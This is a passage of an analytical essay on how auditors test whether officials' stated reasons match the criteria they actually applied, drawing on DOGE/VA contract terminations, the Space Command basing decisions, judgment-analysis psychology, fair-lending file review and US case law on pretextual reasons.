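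The inspector general reviewed procedure and found that contracting officials had generally followed federal purchasing rules, but also that VA had given officials less than 11 hours on 21 February 2025 to examine 1,049 contract actions. Four days later, VA advisers and DOGE representatives ordered terminations to go ahead although some offices had not finished. This is good reason to doubt that officials applied the criteria carefully to every contract, but it does not show which contracts they got wrong.

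VA had designed a questionnaire for these reviews that asked, for instance, whether a contract provided direct care. An auditor could compare the answers with what happened to each contract, and check whether officials had completed the questionnaire before the order to terminate. An error-prone AI tool that, according to ProPublica, VA used to pick out contracts for possible cancellation may also have influenced the decisions. If terminations followed the tool's output where it differed from the questionnaire answers, the output would be better evidence of the criteria applied.

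### Telling a slip from a known error or a changed method

When a recomputed figure differs from the published one, the auditor still has to work out why. An honest slip, such as a mistyped score, is usually isolated, and people tend to correct it once someone points it out. But software can repeat one slip across a whole list, as VA's dashboard seems to have done, so a regular pattern of errors does not prove intent.

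To show that someone knew about an error and left it uncorrected, an auditor needs evidence that a person who could have fixed the figure learned it was wrong, and that the organisation later published or relied on it anyway.

The Wall of Receipts comes close to such a case. In April 2025, DOGE claimed $1.76 billion in savings from terminating a contract for computer support at military hospitals and clinics. DOGE then met defence officials and agreed to leave the contract in place. It kept updating the page until January 2026 but did not remove the claim. It could make such corrections, since it removed 415 leases from the page after the government dropped plans to end them.

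Recomputation alone might have missed this error. According to Military Times' *DOGE said it saved $1.7 billion by terminating a military health IT contract* (2026), DOGE's data gave the contract a total value of about $1.83 billion, with $62 million obligated. Subtracting one from the other gives roughly the savings DOGE claimed, but the contract had not been terminated. GAO discovered this by checking the contract file and talking to the officials responsible. It is still unclear whether anyone knowingly kept the claim up, because DOGE has stayed silent and the people who met the defence officials may not have been the people who ran the page.

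That error was in a published total, and correcting it would not have changed who held the contract. A known error is more serious when it affects a selection. Suppose an official at the ministry in the two-applicant example notices B's mistyped need score before the award letter goes out and does not correct it. The typo was an honest mistake, but the official now knows that the published weights favour A, so citing those weights as the reason for B's award would be a pretext.

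The best evidence of a changed method is a formula other than the disclosed one that reproduces many of the published figures exactly, as GAO found for 1,431 contracts. Sorting these items by date may show whether the organisation switched methods or whether different staff used different methods all along. The undisclosed method is not necessarily worse. GAO treats deobligated money as a cost saving and a lower spending limit as only a possible saving, so DOGE's figures may have been more realistic where it counted deobligations. Those figures still did not match the stated method, because the page told readers that DOGE had used another formula.

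### Testing whether an error is decisive

The size of an error is a poor guide to whether it changed a decision. VA overstated one contract by about $21 billion, but if the dashboard only tracked contracts that VA had already terminated, the error cannot have caused the termination. By contrast, an error of a few points on a score sheet can change who gets a grant.

Auditors can test whether an error affected the outcome by correcting it and applying the stated rule again. With weighted scores, an error of *e* points on a factor with weight *w* changes the total by *w* × *e*. The error can reverse a ranking only if this change is larger than the gap between the correct totals. In the two-applicant example, A leads by 3 points and need has a weight of 0.5, so an error in B's need score would have to exceed 6 points (3 ÷ 0.5) to reverse the ranking. An error of exactly 6 points would produce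 a tie. The error would have to exceed 10 points on readiness (weight 0.3) or 15 points on value for money (weight 0.2).

Errors that wouldn't change the result individually can change it together, so the auditor has to test them in combination too. For example, if the typist overstates B's need by 4 points and understates A's readiness by 4, B's total rises to 67 and A's falls to 66.8, so B wins.

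The effect of an error also depends on whether the rule compares applicants with each other or with a fixed threshold. Suppose a spreadsheet fault adds 10 points to everyone's need score. Both totals rise by 5, so A still wins a competition for a single grant. But if the ministry funds every applicant that scores at least 70, the fault raises A to 73 and B to 70, and both wrongly receive money. Scoring errors in AI evaluations can likewise change the outcome when a developer compares the result with a safety threshold.

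Auditors can sometimes tell whether an error changed the result without knowing the correct score. Suppose the spreadsheet shows 70 for B's need, and the original score sheet is smudged. If the auditor can establish that the true score was between 55 and 60, B's correct total was at most 65 and the error changed the result. If the true score could have been anything from 55 to 70, B might have deserved to win, so the auditor cannot tell.

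## What can an auditor conclude when records are missing?

An auditor who compares stated reasons with applied criteria may find that they differ, that they match, or that the evidence cannot show whether they match. People often misread this third, undetermined finding. The decision-maker's supporters take it to mean that the auditor found nothing wrong, while critics take it as a sign that someone hid something.

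If the surviving records don't show which criteria were applied, an auditor can conclude only that the stated reasons are unverified. Suppose the ministry in the two-applicant example kept only the letter telling B that it had won. To report a match, the auditor would need positive evidence, such as score sheets and weights that together put B ahead. To report a mismatch, the auditor would need evidence that something else produced the award. Reporting "no evidence of favouritism" would be true but misleading, because most readers would take it to clear the ministry when there was no evidence of fair scoring either. GAO followed this rule with the Wall of Receipts, where it treated the savings it could not reproduce as unverified rather than false.

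### When evidence is sufficient

GAO's performance audits must rest on "sufficient, appropriate evidence to provide a reasonable basis" for their findings, a standard phrase that appears in GAO's *U.S. Space Command* (2025). In the Yellow Book, "sufficient" refers to the quantity of evidence and "appropriate" to its quality, meaning its relevance, validity and reliability. A large quantity does not make up for poor quality. If twenty officials repeat an explanation they all heard from their director, the auditor has only one source for it.

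The standard does not set a percentage, and the amount of evidence an auditor needs depends on the claim. An award letter with no supporting records is enough for a finding about the ministry's record-keeping, but far too little to report that the minister intervened.

Auditors generally trust a record made at the time over a later recollection. People forget, and once they know how a decision turned out, they may remember their reasons as clearer than they were. By the time they are interviewed, they also know what the complaint is and can fit their account to it. An assessor who wrote down a score in March could not have known which scores she would have to defend in October. Auditors can also check a dated document against other documents, which they often can't do with a recollection.

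A record made at the time of a decision can still be incomplete or dishonest. Sport Australia's first-round briefing, for example, left out that 89 of its recommendations had come from the minister's office. Working papers are usually better evidence than a memo written for the file, because officials rely on them to do their jobs and would mislead themselves by falsifying them. A recollection can also be good evidence when it damages the person who offers it.

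### Choosing a headquarters for Space Command

US Space Command runs American military operations in space. President Trump ordered its creation in December 2018, and the Air Force had to choose its permanent headquarters. In May 2019 the Air Force secretary approved six candidate bases, all space installations that already hosted related units. Four were in Colorado, including Peterson in Colorado Springs, which became the provisional headquarters. The others were Vandenberg in California and Redstone Arsenal in Huntsville, Alabama.

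In March 2020 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, had the Air Force start again with a different method. It invited communities in all 50 states to nominate themselves, and 66 did. Fifty passed a first screening, and experts scored those on 21 weighted criteria, grouped under mission (40 points), capacity (30), community (15) and cost (15). The six highest scorers advanced to a final round. Only two of them, Redstone and Peterson, had been on the 2019 list.

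The method changed again in the final round. After site visits, staff placed each of the six finalists in the top, middle or bottom third on each criterion. These placings don't show the size of a lead, because a site slightly better than its rivals and one far better would both go in the top third. To repeat the choice, an auditor would need the evidence behind each placing and a rule for combining each site's 21 placings into one result.

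If a decision-maker announces a new method and follows it, the change does not create a mismatch between the stated criteria and those applied. But it can raise the suspicion that someone disliked the result the old method was about to produce, and only evidence from the time of the change could settle that.

### Who chose Huntsville?

The Air Force announced Huntsville as its preferred location on 13 January 2021, a week before Trump left office. Members of Congress suspected political influence, and their requests led to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force Selection Process* (2022). According to the inspector general, Air Force Secretary Barbara Barrett made the decision, based "in part" on her staff's evaluation. But Trump told an Alabama radio show in August 2021 that he had chosen the state "single-handedly".

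The dates fit either account. High-ranking officials met at the White House on 11 January, and the memo formally recommending Huntsville to Barrett is dated 12 January. As in the Australian case, the written advice came after someone more senior had had a chance to make the choice. But Redstone had reached the final six on scores from 2020, and Trump was speaking seven months after the meeting, to an audience that would be glad to hear him take the credit. Both accounts could also be partly true, if Barrett signed off on a choice that Trump had already made or approved.

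The inspector general's team interviewed 34 witnesses, including Barrett but not Esper. It concluded that the process was lawful and had reasonably identified Huntsville, and SpaceNews reported that it found no improper political influence. But the team could not fully verify the rankings of the six finalists because documents were missing. KOAA's *DoD Office of Inspector General releases Space Command relocation report* quotes the inspector general as finding 10 of the 21 criteria "reasonable and accurate". The inspector general asked the Air Force to recheck its analysis of three criteria: childcare, housing affordability, and access to support for service members and veterans.

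Calling a process reasonable is a weaker conclusion than finding that the stated reasons match the criteria actually applied. It means that a sensible official could have chosen Huntsville through that process. The rankings would have been the main evidence that these officials did choose it that way.

GAO's *U.S. Space Command* (2022) compared the Air Force's process with 21 of GAO's best practices for an "analysis of alternatives", a structured comparison of options, and found significant shortfalls in transparency and credibility. The Air Force fully or substantially met seven practices, partially met seven, and minimally met or did not meet the other seven. GAO groups the practices under four marks of a sound analysis: comprehensive, well-documented, credible and unbiased. It scores each practice from 1 to 5 and averages the scores within each group. Only one of the four groups reached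 the average of 3.5 needed to count as substantially met.

Air Force officials replied that they had not used these practices because they were neither required nor relevant to choosing bases. GAO disagreed about their relevance. A poor score against the practices is a reason to trust the analysis less, whichever site it favoured. It does not show that the Air Force applied different criteria from the ones it stated, because the Air Force had never claimed to follow these practices.

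Neither review establishes whether the 21 criteria or something else led to the choice of Huntsville. The criteria could have led to it, but an auditor cannot determine whether they did without the missing documents and a settled account of the White House's role.

### The repeat analysis and the president's choice

From May 2022 to June 2023, the Air Force reexamined its work under a new secretary, Frank Kendall. A private firm calculated that moving to Huntsville would cost $426 million less over 15 years than staying in Colorado Springs. It also found that the command would become fully operational soonest in Colorado Springs. The two cities tied on the supply of qualified workers, the most influential criterion apart from cost. Kendall later said that Huntsville had the lower costs and Colorado Springs the lowest operational risk. The choice therefore depended largely on how much weight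 to give cost and risk, and his staff continued to recommend Huntsville.

The repeat had weaknesses. The Air Force tested the command's expected staff of 1,800 in some parts of the analysis, but kept requirements for parking and floor space based on 1,450. Those doing the work also knew which answer their department had already announced, and officials described the exercise to GAO as a revalidation of it. Even a perfect repeat could only have shown that Huntsville was a defensible choice, not why officials chose it in January 2021.

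Kendall had the authority to decide, and several times his staff expected him to do so. He told GAO that he held back in autumn 2022 because he did not want to announce basing decisions just before the midterm elections. Staff next expected a decision by March 2023. Kendall attributed that delay to news he received in April that the command would be fully operational in Colorado Springs that summer, earlier than planned. The memo with this news is dated 25 April, so unless he had heard informally beforehand, it explains only the delay after that date, not the lack of a decision in March. Defense Department officials could not tell GAO about any work on the review between the end of February and the memo's arrival.

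On 31 July 2023 the department announced that President Biden had chosen Colorado Springs, partly to ensure "peak readiness" in space. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Roles and Processes* (2025) confirms that the Air Force secretary had never announced a final decision. When GAO asked for Biden's rationale, the department referred it to the White House, which declined in October 2024 to provide more information, citing presidential communications. GAO also failed to learn what was in a memo the Air Force and the White House exchanged in November 2022, or who attended a meeting about the decision that December.

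The Air Force's files support the stated reason, since its own analysis had found the lowest operational risk in Colorado Springs. But this shows only that Biden could have relied on readiness. Without a record of how he weighed it against the cost, an auditor cannot say whether he did. GAO did not try to determine this. It said it had met its objectives without the White House's help. Those objectives were to describe the steps officials took, compare the Air Force's repeat with 11 of the best practices, and report on the state of the headquarters. GAO expressly declined to judge whether the Air Force or the president had chosen correctly.

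Trump reversed Biden's choice in September 2025 and announced that the headquarters would move to Huntsville. He said that Colorado's use of postal voting had been a big factor. None of the Air Force's 21 criteria concerned how a state runs its elections. An auditor doesn't need to infer this unlisted factor from the files, because Trump named it himself, but his remark is not evidence of the reasons for the 2021 decision.

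### A spending review that cannot account for its results

The Space Command files at least show what each official chose, whereas the Agriculture Department could not show what its officials chose in a review of federal awards. In January 2025 Trump directed agencies to review money from two Biden-era laws on infrastructure and climate, and to modify or cancel projects that did not fit his priorities. By the end of September 2025 the department had committed $32.2 billion from those laws.

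According to GAO's *Funding Status*, published in September 2026, the department searched in its review for awards that used racial, ethnic or gender preferences, or that promoted climate or environmental justice initiatives. Senior leaders made the final decisions, and officials said they had finished by 30 June 2025. The department's data listed 34 terminated contracts worth $67 million, but GAO concluded that the data were not reliable enough to establish the status of every award reviewed. Officials also could not specify which awards they had approved or modified.

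Auditors of these decisions would have the stated criteria but no reliable list of outcomes. They could check the 34 contracts, and if some had nothing to do with climate or preferences, that would point to an unlisted factor. They could not check whether the department had spared other awards with the same features as the ones it terminated, because nobody can say which awards it spared.

Other agencies reported their decisions. The Energy Department told GAO that it had cancelled 155 projects worth $9.1 billion and let others worth $19.6 billion continue. In July 2026 GAO reported that a group of agencies had approved about 9,500 awards and cancelled about 800, with more than 2,500 still pending. These reports make it harder for the Agriculture Department to argue that nobody could have kept track. But even a complete list of decisions would not show which criteria the agencies applied.

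GAO's *Department of Agriculture*, from November 2026, concerns a different gap at the same department. In July 2025 the department announced a plan to move thousands of jobs out of the Washington area to five regional hubs. GAO asked what analysis the department had done beforehand and got no answer. Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins dismissed the review as "veiled partisan shenanigans" (Heckman, 2026, *Planning behind USDA employee relocations ‘unknown,’ after agency chief rebuffs watchdog’s review*).

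GAO called the extent of the department's analysis "unknown" rather than concluding that the department had done none. It said that the department had not responded to its requests, and listed what Congress and the public therefore cannot know, such as whether officials had examined the effect on services. This is a good way to write an undetermined finding because readers can see what is missing and who failed to supply it.

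### How far a missing record should move a judgement

A missing record is some evidence of a mismatch if officials who depart from their stated criteria are less likely to keep records. The strength of that evidence depends on how often records go missing when there is no mismatch. Suppose that 20% of an agency's decisions are mismatched, and that records are missing for 60% of those and 30% of the rest. For 100 decisions, the numbers would be as follows.

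| | Record missing | Record kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Matched | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

Of the 36 decisions with missing records, 12 are mismatched. Learning that a record is missing therefore raises the probability of a mismatch from 20% to 33%. That is a good reason to investigate further, but an auditor who treated every missing record as proof of a mismatch would be wrong two times in three.

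The calculation is simpler in odds. The odds of a mismatch start at 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Records are twice as likely to be missing when there is a mismatch (60% against 30%), so the odds double to 1 to 2. If records were missing for 60% of all decisions, matched or not, the odds would not change. If they were missing for 60% of mismatched decisions but only 5% of the others, the odds would rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

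Auditors rarely know these rates, but they can look at how the same office handled its other files. An empty folder means little if the office loses half its paperwork, but much more if it has complete files for its other 49 grants.

The conclusion also depends on why the record is missing. It may never have been made, or it may have been lost, destroyed or withheld. A White House that routinely protects presidential communications would probably withhold them whether or not the stated reason was true, so its refusal is weak evidence that the reason was false. Destroying a file after an audit begins is much stronger evidence, because an official whose file supported the stated reason would normally want to keep it.

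Several missing records are not always stronger evidence than one. If two documents went missing independently, each at the rates above, the odds would double twice and the probability would reach 50%. But if both were in a folder that someone accidentally deleted, the second loss would provide no further evidence.

### Do audits teach officials to write less down?

The Australian auditors relied on a spreadsheet and a written account of the minister's office favouring certain seats. Other officials could learn from that case not to write such things down. Someone who wants to use an unlisted criterion can give the instruction by telephone, in a meeting without minutes, or in self-deleting messages. If officials can lose their careers over a documented mismatch between the stated and actual criteria, but face only mild criticism for missing records, they are safer keeping no records. Honest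 officials may also stop recording doubts and disagreements that could look bad later.

This objection is stronger for some decisions than for others. The minister's office in Australia was sorting about 2,000 applications and could hardly have done so from memory, but a president choosing between two cities doesn't need a spreadsheet.

One remedy is to require officials to keep records. US law already requires federal agencies to document their decisions adequately, and Air Force rules required staff to retain records of basing decisions. The inspector general still could not verify the rankings, and asked the Air Force secretary to consider reminding staff of the rule. A requirement works better when officials cannot finish the task without making the record. Sport Australia's new software, for example, rejects a score that has no reasons attached. In March 2024 the Air Force also ordered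 its basing staff to document their assessments of risks to the mission, which led GAO to close its 2022 recommendation.

The other reply is to penalize the body that failed to keep the record by making a finding against it. For example, a legislature could require a ministry to rerun any competition it cannot document.

These measures would also change what an auditor can infer from a missing record. Suppose they lead honest officials to keep better files, so that records are missing for only 10% of matched decisions but still for 60% of mismatched ones. A missing record would then raise the probability of a mismatch from 20% to 60%. But if fear of audits makes honest officials write as little as dishonest ones, a missing record would leave the probability at 20%. The objection therefore depends heavily on how honest officials respond.

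Neither reply helps much when the auditor cannot get the records. The Air Force kept enough records for GAO to follow most of the Air Force's repeat analysis, but the president made the final choice in 2023, and the White House would not explain it.

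## Can statistics reveal criteria that nobody wrote down?

Statistics can reveal an unwritten criterion if it influenced enough decisions. A single unexplained choice, such as where to put a headquarters, fits many different rules. But if an office has decided hundreds of applications, an auditor can look for the rule that best reproduces those decisions.

### Reading weights off the decisions

Psychologists call this technique judgment analysis or policy capturing. Both terms came out of informal discussions at a US Air Force personnel laboratory, according to the Brunswik Society (2022). An important precursor was the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's work on how clinicians combine information, which Dhami and Mumpower (2018) describe in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*.

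The auditor lists what the decision-maker knew about each case, then uses regression, which finds the weights that bring predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones. For the ministry in the two-applicant example, the equation might be:

total = constant + *a* × need + *b* × readiness + *c* × value for money + *d* × targeted + error

"Targeted" is 1 for applicants in districts the minister might want to favour and 0 for everyone else. The error term covers whatever the listed factors do not explain. If the ministry followed its published rule, the estimates of *a*, *b* and *c* should be near 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and *d* should be near zero. If the estimate of *d* is 5, applicants in targeted districts received about five points more than others with the same scores.

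A few cases are enough to work out the weights when the scoring is perfectly consistent. Totals of 64 for A and 67 for B suggest that the ministry swapped the weights of need and readiness. If only the three published factors counted and their weights add up to 100%, no other weights give both totals. But if B might also have received a bonus for its district, many combinations of weights and bonus fit the totals. Human assessors are also inconsistent, so auditors need far more cases than factors. When the files record only who won, auditors can use logistic regression, which predicts the odds of an award instead of a score.

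### Do officials know their own criteria?

Auditors also interview officials, but even sincere answers can be wrong. Psychologists have tested the accuracy of such answers by comparing the weight people say they give each factor with the weight implied by their decisions.

Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, studied two stockbrokers. Broker A named 11 factors as the fewest he could comfortably use to judge a stock. Slovic invented 128 companies and gave each factor one of two values, such as high or low dividend yield, in combinations that let him separate most of the factors' effects. Both brokers rated every company from 1 (strongly against buying) to 9 (strongly in favour). Afterwards, each broker divided 100 points among the factors to show how much they had influenced him.

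Broker A's points closely matched his ratings, and Broker B's matched less well. The brokers also overestimated how alike they were. A had recruited B because he thought their approaches were similar, but their ratings correlated at only 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Even Broker A's good result depends on the measure of importance. He gave companies with good near-term prospects an average rating of 6.70 and those with poor prospects 4.53, a difference of 2.17. The past year's performance made a difference of only 0.43. By this measure, prospects mattered about five times as much as past performance. But prospects explained about 26 times as much of the variation in his ratings, because that measure squares the differences. Neither broker's points came close to matching the second measure.

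*Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* argues for using the raw regression weight, the expected change in the rating for each unit of change in a factor. This suits auditors because published weights work the same way.

Broker A's results also show how a simple equation can lead to a false accusation. Only six of his 11 factors had a statistically significant effect on their own, but four of the other five mattered in combination with something else. For example, he preferred a high dividend yield when a company's profit margins were falling and a low yield when they were rising, and the two effects nearly cancelled out on average. An equation that left out such combinations could make it seem that he had misreported all five factors. An auditor studying expert judgment therefore has to test combinations of factors before concluding that someone ignored one.

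Two brokers are too few to show how common self-knowledge is. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed a much larger literature in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (1971). According to Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the review concluded that self-insight was poor, with serious discrepancies in every study that compared reported weights with actual ones. Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that almost all of these studies found at least some correspondence.

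Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often cannot observe how they reach a judgment, and that when asked for their reasons, they name whatever seems a plausible cause. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by compared the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

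In another experiment, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked participants to read a job application from a would-be counsellor. The researchers varied five facts, including her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, to measure how each changed participants' ratings of her. Participants' reports of these effects correlated with the true effects at 0.94 for ratings of her intelligence, but at −0.31 for ratings of how much they liked her. Other people, who guessed how such facts would affect them without seeing the application, did about equally well, with a correlation of 0.98 for intelligence.

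Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who accurately report how they made a judgment can do so because they know the accepted rules for making it. This would explain why stockbrokers and clinical psychologists report their reasoning fairly accurately, since they learn in training how to weigh the evidence.

Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that some of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. A reanalysis of the job-application experiment found clear evidence that participants had access to their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded that they mostly chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that the shoppers may have denied that position affected their choices to avoid looking silly.

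*Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) criticises older studies of how much weight people give each feature of a choice. Those studies relied on noisy estimates and often required more than 100 judgments, which probably tired people and led them to take shortcuts. Some of the apparent lack of self-knowledge may therefore be measurement error. In Cash and Oppenheimer's method, people choose among three imaginary homes 14 times, then report what percentage of their decision rested on each of six features. They found that people who knew their own weights better were also more satisfied with their choices.

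Much of this dispute is about whether people can observe their own reasoning, but it matters more to an auditor whether their reports are accurate. The experiments give good reason to think that an official can misreport her criteria without lying. A gap between what she says in an interview and the weights implied by her decisions is therefore evidence that her account is inaccurate, but not, on its own, that it is a pretext.

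Even an accurate answer may only repeat the guidelines, as when an official says that need counted for half. Nisbett and Wilson proposed checking whether people's reports predict their actual weights any better than the rules they were taught do. Auditors could likewise check whether an official's account explains the awards better than the published weights do, since otherwise the interview adds nothing to the guidelines.

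### Comparing similar files

An auditor can also put two similar applications side by side and ask why one succeeded and the other failed. US bank examiners do this when they check whether lenders treat applicants differently because of race, sex or another trait that the law forbids them to consider. Five federal agencies issued the method together, in the FDIC's *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*. (The FDIC is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits.)

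The procedure is called comparative file review. According to the trade site BankersOnline, examiners start with the most qualified of the refused applicants from the group of concern. These refusals are the hardest to explain by the bank's stated standards. The examiners then look for approved applicants outside the group who were no better qualified. In *Opportunity for Co-borrowers w/insuff credit*, a thread on a bankers' forum, Rocky P (2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses an applicant with a credit score of 590 and approves one with 580.

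One such pair proves little, because the bank may have had another reason. Suppose the bank says the applicant with 590 had changed jobs too often. The examiner can check whether the bank approved people outside the group who had changed jobs just as often. If it did, the explanation fails. The handbook of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has an appendix on evaluating banks' responses to this kind of evidence. Another appendix covers marginal transactions, the applications a bank could reasonably have decided either way. An unstated criterion is most likely to change the result in those cases.

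An appendix in the FDIC's *IV. Fair Lending* allows examiners to review fewer files if the bank has policies that tend to prevent unequal treatment. This saves time, but a smaller sample is less likely to reveal that staff ignore a policy.

An auditor of grants could use the same approach, starting with the highest-scoring applicants that missed out and looking for winners with lower scores. Two files are rarely identical, so officials can usually point to some difference.

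Paired tests avoid this problem. The tester invents two applications that differ in only one trait and submits both, so a hidden difference in merit cannot explain different results. The Nisbett and Bellows experiment used the same logic by varying the facts about the counsellor. RATA Associates' *Comparative File Review vs Matched-Pair Testing* (2026), a consultancy's guide, warns that people in the software industry confuse paired testing with file review, which uses real applicants.

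Suppose an auditor gives the ministry's assessors 20 pairs of invented applications, identical except for the district. In 14 pairs, the assessors treat both applications alike. In the other six, they recommend only the one from the targeted district. If district made no difference, each of those six would have been equally likely to go the other way, so the chance of all six favouring the targeted district would be ½⁶, or about 1.6%.

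This would be strong evidence about how the assessors behave now, at least if they did not know about the test, but weaker evidence about last year's awards, which different people may have assessed. It would miss favouritism by a minister's office that changes the list after the assessors have finished.

### Could the pattern be chance?

The Australian auditors could compare their electorate figures with a preference that the minister's office had written down. Suppose instead that an auditor has only the results. A ministry received 40 applications of equal merit, 20 of them from targeted districts, and made 20 awards. Applications from the targeted districts received 14 awards and the others received six.

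If district played no part, every possible set of 20 winners was equally likely. There are about 137.8 billion such sets, and in about 1.77 billion of them the targeted half gets 14 awards or more. A split at least this favourable to the targeted half would therefore arise by chance about 1.3% of the time. If the auditor had no reason to suspect favouritism in a particular direction, it would be fairer to count splits this lopsided either way, which would arise about 2.6% of the time.

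The result depends heavily on the number of decisions.

| Applications (half targeted) | Awards | Awards to targeted half | Chance of a split at least this favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 10% |
| 20 | 10 | 7 | 9% |
| 40 | 20 | 14 | 1.3% |
| 80 | 40 | 28 | 0.03% |

The first row has the most lopsided split, with 80% of awards going to the targeted half, but it is the weakest evidence in the table because it covers only five awards. All five would have to go to the targeted half for the result to meet the conventional 5% significance threshold. In a programme this small, a ministry could favour certain districts quite strongly without an auditor being able to detect it from the results. Small numbers are also a serious obstacle to using statistics on AI developers' release decisions.

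Even with 40 applications, the size of the preference is very uncertain. The odds of an award were 14 to 6 in the targeted half and 6 to 14 in the other, so they were about 5.4 times as high in the targeted half. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 1.4 to 21. The auditor still has fairly good evidence that something favoured the targeted half.

The 1.3% is the probability that a split this lopsided would arise by chance if the ministry favoured no one, not the probability that the ministry is innocent. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 grant programmes favour targeted districts, and that half of those, or 50, produce such a split. Of the 900 that don't favour anyone, about 12 will produce one by chance. An auditor who accused all 62 would be wrong about 12 of them, or roughly one in five.

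The risk is greater if the auditor searches for patterns. Someone who compares winners and losers on 20 unrelated features of their districts has about a 23% chance of finding at least one result as unlikely as this, even if none of the features mattered. It is therefore best to choose the feature before looking at the awards, and for a specific reason, such as a complaint or a campaign document. An auditor who finds a pattern by searching can test it on another year's awards.

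### Other explanations for the same pattern

Ruling out chance does not show that officials considered the district. Something else may have differed between the two halves.

The merit scores might leave out a factor that officials used. Suppose 20 of the 40 applicants had planning permission, 14 of them in the targeted half, and the ministry funded exactly those 20. Planning permission then accounts for the whole difference between districts, because only applicants who had it won, wherever they were. The auditor can check this by taking planning permission from the application files and adding it to the equation. It also matters whether officials knew at the time who had permission, since they cannot have applied a factor they knew nothing about.

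Sometimes the auditor knows about the other factor but cannot separate it from the suspected one. Suppose 18 of the 20 applicants from targeted districts are rural, but only two of the other applicants are. The ministry says it was helping rural areas. Only the two urban applications from targeted districts and the two rural ones from elsewhere can help the auditor tell the explanations apart. Regression will still produce a weight for each factor, but the weights will be very imprecise. Further rounds would help, especially if the list of targeted districts changed between them while the rural areas stayed the same. If the awards changed with the list, the ministry's explanation would be hard to believe. Invented applications would also help, because the auditor can create as many urban ones from targeted districts as needed.

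The merit scores can themselves be biased. If assessors gave targeted applicants a few extra points, applicants with equal recorded scores were not equally good, and a regression on those scores would understate the favouritism or miss it. If assessors instead marked targeted applicants too harshly, a minister who gave them more awards may have been correcting the mistake. To check for either bias, the auditor can have new assessors score the applications with names and locations removed. Drafts of the original scores can also help if they show that someone raised marks after learning where an applicant was.

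The hardest problem is that different rules can give the same results. In the two-applicant example, if value for money keeps its 20% weight, B beats A under any weight on need below 40%, so we cannot tell from the award alone whether the ministry gave need 30% or 10%. More awards narrow the range, but slowly if the factors tend to rise and fall together. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that even formulas with random weights can predict outcomes better than judges do. If the exact weights matter so little, a formula that reproduces most of a ministry's awards may not be the one the ministry used.

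An auditor can distinguish between candidate rules by looking for cases where they disagree. Suppose X scores 90 for need and 60 for readiness, Y scores 60 and 70, and both score 50 for value for money, which has a weight of 20% under either rule. If need has a weight of 30% and readiness 50%, X wins by 67 to 63. If need has a weight of 10% and readiness 70%, Y wins by 65 to 61. If the files contain no such pair, the auditor can ask the assessors to score an invented one.

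The same approach works for unlisted criteria. The ministry might have given targeted districts a few bonus points, or its minister might have reserved 14 awards for them. Either rule could produce the split in the 40-application example. In a later round with fewer or weaker applications from targeted districts, those districts would win fewer awards under the bonus but 14 again under the quota. If there was no later round, the auditor needs a document or a witness to determine which rule was used.

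## When do courts reject a stated reason as not the real one?

A court can order officials to hand over documents and testify under oath, and this evidence is often needed to tell which of two possible rules the officials applied. In lawsuits against the US government, however, judges rarely order this. They usually assume that the agency meant the reason it gave, and check whether that reason is good enough to support the decision. They reject a stated reason as not the real one only if the evidence against it is unusually strong or the government concedes the point.

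### The reasons an agency gave at the time

American courts judge a federal agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave when it acted. The Supreme Court set out this rule in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). Managers of a utility company had bought its shares during a reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company. The SEC believed that earlier court decisions on managers' duties required this, but the Supreme Court disagreed. The SEC's lawyers also argued that the agency's experience with reorganisations justified the order, but the Court would not uphold it on a ground the SEC had not relied on at the time.

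The Court applied the same rule in 2020 to the Trump administration's attempt to end DACA, a programme that protects people from deportation if they came to the United States as children. The homeland security secretary had offered new reasons nine months after the original decision, and the Court disregarded them. An agency may expand on its original reasons or make a fresh decision, but it may not defend an old decision with new reasons. GAO treats late explanations similarly.

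*Chenery* bars after-the-fact justifications but doesn't test whether the original reason was sincere, so an agency that records a false reason when it makes its decision still complies with the rule.

*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) governs when a court may look beyond an official's stated reasons. Transport Secretary Volpe had approved a motorway through a park in Memphis. Federal law allowed this only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative, and Volpe had not explained why he thought there was none. The Supreme Court found the government's sworn statements inadequate because they were written for the lawsuit. It told the trial judge to review the full administrative record, which was the material Volpe had before him when he decided. The judge could also question officials if the record did not explain the decision. But where officials had recorded their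 reasons at the time, the Court required "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before anyone could question them about their thinking.

This protects officials from having to testify about every decision that someone dislikes. It also makes it harder for challengers to prove bad faith, because they need some evidence of it before they can get access to more, and the agency compiles the record. The Australian auditors, by contrast, could demand emails and testimony without first proving anything.

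### The census citizenship question

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the challengers overcame this barrier. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had announced in March 2018 that the next census would ask about US citizenship. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau had advised against the question because it expected fewer households with noncitizens to respond and thought existing government records would give better data.

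Three months later, Ross issued a second memo acknowledging that he had begun considering the question soon after taking office and had asked the Justice Department whether it would support the idea. The trial judge ordered the government to disclose more, and the two sides eventually added over 12,000 pages to the record. The Supreme Court thought the judge had allowed questioning of officials too early, but that the new pages ultimately justified it.

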